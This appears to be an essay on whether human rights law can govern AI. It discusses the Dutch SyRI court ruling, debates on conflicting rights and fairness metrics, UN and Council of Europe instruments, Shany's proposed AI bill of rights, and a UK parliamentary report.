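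Human rights law barely appears in this writing. The productivity and Web3 essays cite no human rights treaty and do not mention the UDHR. In the podcast she talks about values, incentives and audits, and in the 2025 article rights come up only in a remark by a panelist from Amnesty International. This may be partly because of the intended readers, since an executive can act on advice about audits more easily than on Article 17 of the ICCPR. The evidence for her human rights program on AI therefore has to come mostly from her book and interviews, and from cases other people brought.

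### A Dutch court and a fraud-detection system

One such case, which Renieris does not use in these essays, concerned SyRI, a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labor fraud. Under rules that took effect in 2014, municipalities, the tax authority and benefits agencies could jointly ask the minister of social affairs to run it, usually on a particular neighborhood. The agencies pooled their records, which could cover seventeen categories, including work, housing, education, debts and health insurance. A central bureau replaced the names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It then restored the names of people who matched, and government analysts reviewed them. Anyone who still looked suspicious was named in a "risk report", which marked them as worth investigating but did not itself stop their benefits.

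Civil society organizations sued the state, and on February 5, 2020, the Hague District Court ruled in their favor under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life much as Article 17 of the ICCPR does.

The court first found an interference with private life, because a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life even if no penalty followed. It left open whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to provide a legal basis, because the law failed at a later stage. The court readily accepted the law's aim. Fraud costs a welfare state money and public support, and the judges agreed that the government had a pressing need to fight it, with new technology if necessary.

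The court found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. It told the court that the system used a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself, but the judges could not check this. The law did not require anyone to tell residents that the system had processed their data or produced a report on them, nor did it require an independent body to review beforehand whether a project needed all the data it requested. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighborhoods, and the court saw a risk that the system would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud. Because of the secrecy, the court could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. It held that the legislation violated Article 8 and had no binding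 effect, and the government did not appeal.

This is good evidence that human rights law can decide a case about an opaque system. The claimants had to show a serious interference, but did not have to prove that the model was biased. The government then had to justify the interference, and it could not do so with a model nobody was allowed to inspect.

The case gives less support to Renieris's contrast between human rights and data protection, because the judges used data protection principles to work out what Article 8 required. These included transparency, limits on the purposes data is used for, and collecting no more data than necessary. The right to private life gave the judges the power to set the legislation aside, but much of the detailed standard came from data protection law. The ruling also leaves open whether a government could run a similar system on the same neighborhoods if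 it published its model and added independent review.

### When rights conflict

The philosopher Cansu Canca, who founded the AI Ethics Lab, argued in 2019 that the UDHR cannot replace ethics as a guide for AI. Rights conflict, and the declaration does not rank them or explain how to weigh them, so anyone choosing between them must reason about ethics anyway. Article 29 of the declaration gives her some support, because it allows limits on rights to meet the just requirements of "morality, public order and the general welfare" without defining them.

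Conflicts of this kind are common in AI. For example, an auditor checking whether a hiring model rejects qualified applicants from an ethnic minority needs to know which applicants belong to it, and many of them would rather not say. Collecting this information would serve equality but intrude on privacy. The EU's AI Act allows companies, under strict conditions, to use such data to detect bias in high-risk systems, but legislators had to make that choice themselves because the list of rights did not settle it.

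Renieris seems not to have answered Canca in print. One answer is that in human rights practice, courts do the weighing through a public procedure. They take the questions in a known order, require the government to give reasons, and publish a judgment that the losing side can appeal, as the Hague court did in the SyRI case. A company's ethics board usually does none of this. In a Chatham House article on myths about the subject, the lawyer Kate Jones gives a practical reason to start from human rights. She recalls that agreement on the UDHR and the two covenants took worldwide consultation and political compromise, and she sees no evidence that states would find it easier to agree on AI ethics from scratch.

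This reply works well against the charge that human rights law has no method, but Canca could accept it and keep most of her argument. Judges who follow a procedure know what to ask, but they still have to decide how to weigh an hour of a fraud investigator's time against the privacy of a neighborhood. An engineer also has to choose a design before anyone sues and a court can rule on it.

The gap is clearest in the case of equality. Suppose a fraud model covers two districts of 1,000 people each, with 100 fraudsters in the first and 200 in the second. In both districts, the model catches half of the fraudsters, and half of the people it flags are innocent. By those measures it is equally accurate in both, but it flags 50 of the 900 innocent people in the first district, or about 6%, and 100 of the 800 in the second, or 12.5%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an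 imperfect model cannot equalize all of these error rates when the underlying rates differ. Human rights law requires a reasonable justification for treating the second district's innocent residents worse, but it does not specify which measure of equality the model should satisfy.

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, is more favorable to human rights than Canca. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020), she defends them as a moral compass against the objections that they are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. But she argues that a rights-based framework will fall short unless states clarify how the rights apply to AI, turn some of them into concrete rules, improve enforcement and maintain the social conditions that rights depend on. Her position is probably the most defensible. In the hiring example, the rights identify what is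 at stake, and the AI Act gives the auditor an answer she can use. Renieris's layered view of law is compatible with this approach, although she is warier of technology-specific rules than Smuha is.

### Which AI risks the framework reaches

Human rights law works best when an institution uses AI on people who can show how it affected them, as in benefit decisions, police face recognition and discriminatory hiring. The law works less well when many people are each harmed slightly. If AI-generated falsehoods make a whole electorate a little less able to tell what is true, few voters could prove a violation of their own rights.

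Loss of control is further from what the drafters had in mind. In this scenario, an advanced AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they can no longer stop it. The drafters wrote for a world in which people and institutions commit violations and courts can order a remedy afterward. Renieris has said little about this risk. When prominent researchers warned in May 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, she told BBC News, in *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, that she worried more about risks closer to the present. She expected AI to increase the scale of automated decisions that are "biased, discriminatory, exclusionary". She was describing her priorities, which does not imply that the larger risk is unreal. She also said this before large advances in what AI systems can do.

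The framework does offer a starting point for such risks. Article 6 of the ICCPR protects the right to life, and the Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to it, including those from private actors. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention by failing to adopt adequate climate rules, so a diffuse and partly future danger can create a duty to regulate. But the judges could rely on decades of climate science and internationally agreed temperature limits. A court asked to rule on advanced AI would find much less agreement about how likely loss of control is, which tests would detect it, or when a company should stop training a model.

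## Who is bound, who enforces, and how fast

Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies build most advanced AI. Critics of the human rights approach also object that the law takes decades to change and is too vague to guide an engineer or a regulator. An October 2026 UN resolution on AI is a good test of all these objections.

### What the Human Rights Council asked for

The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on October 6, 2026. It was the council's first detailed resolution on the human rights effects of AI alone. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, a former chair of the Human Rights Committee, describes the text in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the resolution. It has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. The preamble lists rights at risk, including privacy,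 non-discrimination, free expression and decent working conditions.

The resolution reaffirms that international law applies to AI from design through use. It calls on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to act against harmful effects. It recommends that both states and businesses carry out impact assessments and "human rights due diligence", which means looking for the harm their activities may cause and acting on the findings. According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), it also calls for a human to check any decision that involves AI and for a ban on applications that don't respect human rights.

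The resolution is not legally binding, because council resolutions are recommendations. A state that ignores it can breach only treaty duties it already had, and a company breaches none. The resolution may still influence how courts and UN committees read older treaties. It also requires the UN human rights office to report within a year and schedules a council discussion of AI for June 2027.

Shany calls the resolution "a welcome development" but thinks it "falls short in several ways". In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed its attention to economic and social rights and the environment, but regretted that it deals too little with AI surveillance and freedom of assembly and association. Governments negotiated the text, and they also do much of that surveillance.

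Adoption without a vote is also weak evidence of agreement, because states can easily let a text pass when it binds nobody. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that at the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July, the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". Leaving out human rights doesn't prove opposition, since Japan's statement also omitted them and Japan has signed a treaty on the subject.

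### From the state's duty to the company's

Defenders of human rights law reply first that states must protect people from companies. The Human Rights Committee said in 2004 that a state can violate the ICCPR by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate or punish harm by private parties. Suppose a company's tenant-screening software rejects applicants from one ethnic group. A rejected applicant can't sue the company under the ICCPR, but her state violates the treaty if it doesn't ban such discrimination or never enforces the ban.

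How much this helps depends on the state. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but declared that its main articles create no rights people can enforce directly in American courts, and it does not let individuals complain to the committee.

The tenant's own state may have little power over a foreign developer. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, reports that Canadian privacy regulators found that Clearview AI, a US face recognition company, had conducted mass surveillance of Canadians. The company answered that Canadian law did not apply to it. Su takes the finding as a sign that human rights law can address more than individual complaints. But the regulators relied on laws about personal information,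 so the case better supports data protection law, which Renieris considers too narrow.

The second reply is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie developed over several years of consultation and the council endorsed in 2011. They reaffirm the duty of states to protect human rights, add that companies should respect those rights, and call for remedies for victims. Companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm that is directly linked to their products through business partners. Before selling face recognition software to a police force, a developer would therefore have to ask how the force plans to use it.

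No court enforces the principles themselves. In 2025, a UN working group applied them to the AI that states and businesses buy and use (JURIST, *UN says use of artificial intelligence must comply with international human rights*, 2025). It found that existing remedy mechanisms "lack resources and enforcement power" (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*).

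Companies can also choose who assesses them. After a UN investigation found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, the company commissioned a human rights assessment. According to Su, the assessors concluded that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any harm, and two outside researchers later found that the assessors had not adequately examined the most serious effects. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent incitement. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for independent verification of AI, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Independent verification would at least take the choice of assessor away from the company.

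National and EU law can make some of these expectations enforceable. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean mine workers to sue the Canadian company Nevsun in Canada over alleged forced labor and torture. Nevsun already had a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles. The EU went further in 2024 with a directive that requires large companies to carry out due diligence. But in December 2025 EU legislators agreed to limit it to the very largest companies, postpone it to 2029 and drop its common rules on civil liability. The directive also mostly leaves out what customers do with a product after they buy it, which is when much of the harm from AI occurs.

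### A treaty that lets each state choose

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature on September 5, 2024. Unlike Resolution 63/15, the convention binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. Its rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

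Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU made its own declaration about private companies when it ratified, and its AI Act already binds them. For a chatbot company elsewhere, the convention may add little to what the company's government already planned to do.

The wording also gives governments a lot of room. For example, each state must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" but isn't told what counts as adequate. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, reports that the drafters considered a detailed list of rights. People involved in the negotiations told him the drafters dropped the list because agreement seemed politically unachievable.

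The EU ratified the convention on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. In mid-2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no date of entry into force for the EU. The convention therefore could not have bound anyone before autumn 2026, two years after it opened for signature.

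### Decades against months

Two years is fast by the standards of human rights treaties. The UN adopted the ICCPR in December 1966, 18 years after the 1948 UDHR. The covenant needed 35 ratifications and did not enter into force until March 1976, more than 27 years after the declaration.

AI develops on a different timescale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in the year the UN human rights office has to write its report.

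METR's tasks mostly measure ability in software, so a tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times as many violations. The Cold War also made the covenants unusually slow. The Convention on the Rights of the Child took a decade to draft but entered into force in 1990, less than a year after its adoption. Even so, no plausible treaty process could keep up with changes in AI's abilities.

Renieris's position suggests that lawmaking doesn't have to keep pace with technology. Rights that name no technology apply to a new one as soon as it appears. The Hague court, for example, judged SyRI under a convention from 1950. This is a good answer to the complaint that lawmaking is slow, but it doesn't make enforcement faster. The SyRI judgment came about six years after the system's rules took effect. National courts can sometimes act much sooner, and the groups suing over Meta's glasses in Amsterdam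 expect a ruling within a month.

### Shany's case for new rights

Shany accepts that existing rights cover many of the problems with AI, but he thinks stretching them has limits, one of which is that they still leave gaps. A court can derive some duty of transparency from the right to a fair hearing or the ban on arbitrary interference with privacy. Outside such contexts, he finds no general right to know how an AI system reached a decision.

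His other main objection is that when judges and expert committees extend old treaties, they make new law without a democratic process and may provoke a political backlash. He also argues that they produce "mega-rights" such as privacy, which become hard to define and apply. His view is notable because he used to interpret the ICCPR for the UN.

Shany therefore proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven entries.

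| Proposed right | Nearest existing right | What the new right would add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Benefits of science, health, education | Standards for affordability, safety and reliability |
| Privacy protection from harmful AI | Privacy | Rules on inferences, consent and constant surveillance |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Equality | Protection when software disadvantages groups the law does not traditionally list |
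| Transparency and explainability | Fair hearing, access to information | A general right, beyond courts and official decisions |
| Protection from algorithmic manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion | Limits on influence that falls short of controlling thought |
| Human decisions and human interaction | Fair trial, freedom from inhuman treatment | A way to opt out of automation when the stakes are high |
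| Accountability for harm | Effective remedy | Rules for dividing responsibility among developers, sellers and users |

The right to a human decision is the best example of detailed rules that judges would struggle to derive by interpreting existing rights, such as the ban on inhuman treatment. Shany would apply it to welfare, credit, hiring and medical treatment, but not to social media feeds. Tax calculations and parking tickets could stay automated if people had an effective appeal. Human review could satisfy the right if the reviewer had real power to change the result.

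Shany's proposed right against manipulation is more debatable. It is a relative right, so a court could weigh manipulation against its benefits, such as getting people to stop smoking. This would deal sensibly with ordinary advertising, which is hard to classify under an absolute right to freedom of thought. But it also raises Alegre's worry about neurorights, that a weaker new right could displace an absolute one. Shany says his list would complement existing rights, not displace them, but this reduces the danger only if courts agree.

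The proposal is also slower, and does less to bind companies, than its ambition suggests. Shany consulted experts with research centers in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria, and they broadly agreed that states were unlikely to conclude a global treaty. He recommends starting with a non-binding text, as states did with the UDHR. That precedent suggests that binding law may eventually follow, but slowly. He also acknowledges that a non-binding text largely avoids the question of whether companies should have legal duties. Attempts to turn the Guiding Principles into a binding treaty have so far failed.

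Some of the experts Shany consulted preferred to build on existing law gradually, through court rulings and detailed case studies, which is closer to Renieris's position. She doesn't seem to have responded to his proposal in print, although Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has hosted both of them. Her approach seems better for discrimination and state surveillance, because courts can already act on these. Shany has the better argument on explanations and human review in the private sector, where existing rights offer little that a court could apply.

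### How much the rights leave open

Anna Su, a law professor at the University of Toronto, thinks *Beyond Data* largely succeeds in showing that protecting data is not the same as protecting people. In her review, she praises its history of privacy law and its account of what current regulation misses. But she finds the book's call to apply human rights "light on details on what that might look like in practice".

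Renieris thinks the idea that human rights law applies to AI is neither new nor controversial. Contract, tort and antitrust law also apply to AI products. She suggests using the book as a starting point for working out what general rights require in particular areas, and cites Philip Alston's UN report on automated welfare systems as an example.

Su also doubts that better detail would be enough. Privacy became a "ubiquitous mantra" in the same years that companies built businesses on surveillance, so she finds it unclear how human rights could serve as the main framework. She wants later work to ask who should own and control technology companies, and how to govern them. She asks whether a reading of human rights less centered on individual autonomy could address the inequalities built into the digital economy. She also asks whether rights can guide technical design, since lawyers have usually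 treated them as limits on state power.

Renieris doesn't seem to have answered the review in print. Human rights law gives little guidance on ownership. The UN committee that interprets the covenant on economic and social rights said in 1990 that the covenant is neutral between economic systems. A state could nationalize an AI company or leave it in private hands without violating the covenant, as long as it respected people's rights.

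In a 2022 article, Su reports studies from the Global South which found that court cases over social rights tended to benefit middle- and upper-class people more than the poor. Winning a privacy case against police face recognition also leaves intact the market that supplies the technology. But the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required states to change their institutions, especially in cases about torture and the right to life, so human rights cases need not focus only on individuals.

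The article describes both promise and danger in applying human rights to technical design. Computer scientists have at least 21 definitions of fairness, while decades of argument in courts and human rights bodies have narrowed its legal meanings. However, companies may turn rights into a checklist. A lender could document every test it ran on a credit model, then use those records to defend itself against the people the model harmed. Su calls this risk cooptation. She also notes that impact assessments tend to skip the question of whether to build the system at all.

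Her warning applies to Resolution 63/15, which relies heavily on assessments and due diligence. Its preamble also calls for "meaningful human oversight". A company could claim to provide this with a caseworker who reads each file and often overrules the software, or with one who approves two hundred recommendations a day.

### What existing law covers in Britain

The UK should be a favorable case for relying on existing law. People there can enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in national courts, and the UK also has a general equality act, a data protection law modeled on the GDPR and several experienced regulators. Parliament's human rights committee spent more than a year examining whether these protections were enough for AI, receiving over 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings.

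In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on September 14, 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many laws may already apply to AI systems, but called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". No single body coordinates the regulators, and people harmed by AI can find that no regulator covers their case. The committee's examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

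The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, which often have less power to find and fix faults. In a 2020 case over police face recognition in South Wales, for example, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had violated the right to private life because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also breached its equality duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court ruled against the police. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, and a company that only supplies them with software is generally not one.

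The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and responsibility assigned to those best able to prevent harm. Renieris distrusts this kind of technology-specific legislation, although its proposals start from equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The committee's evidence counts against her suspicion of calls for new rules, because in this case the existing rules often did not cover developers at all.
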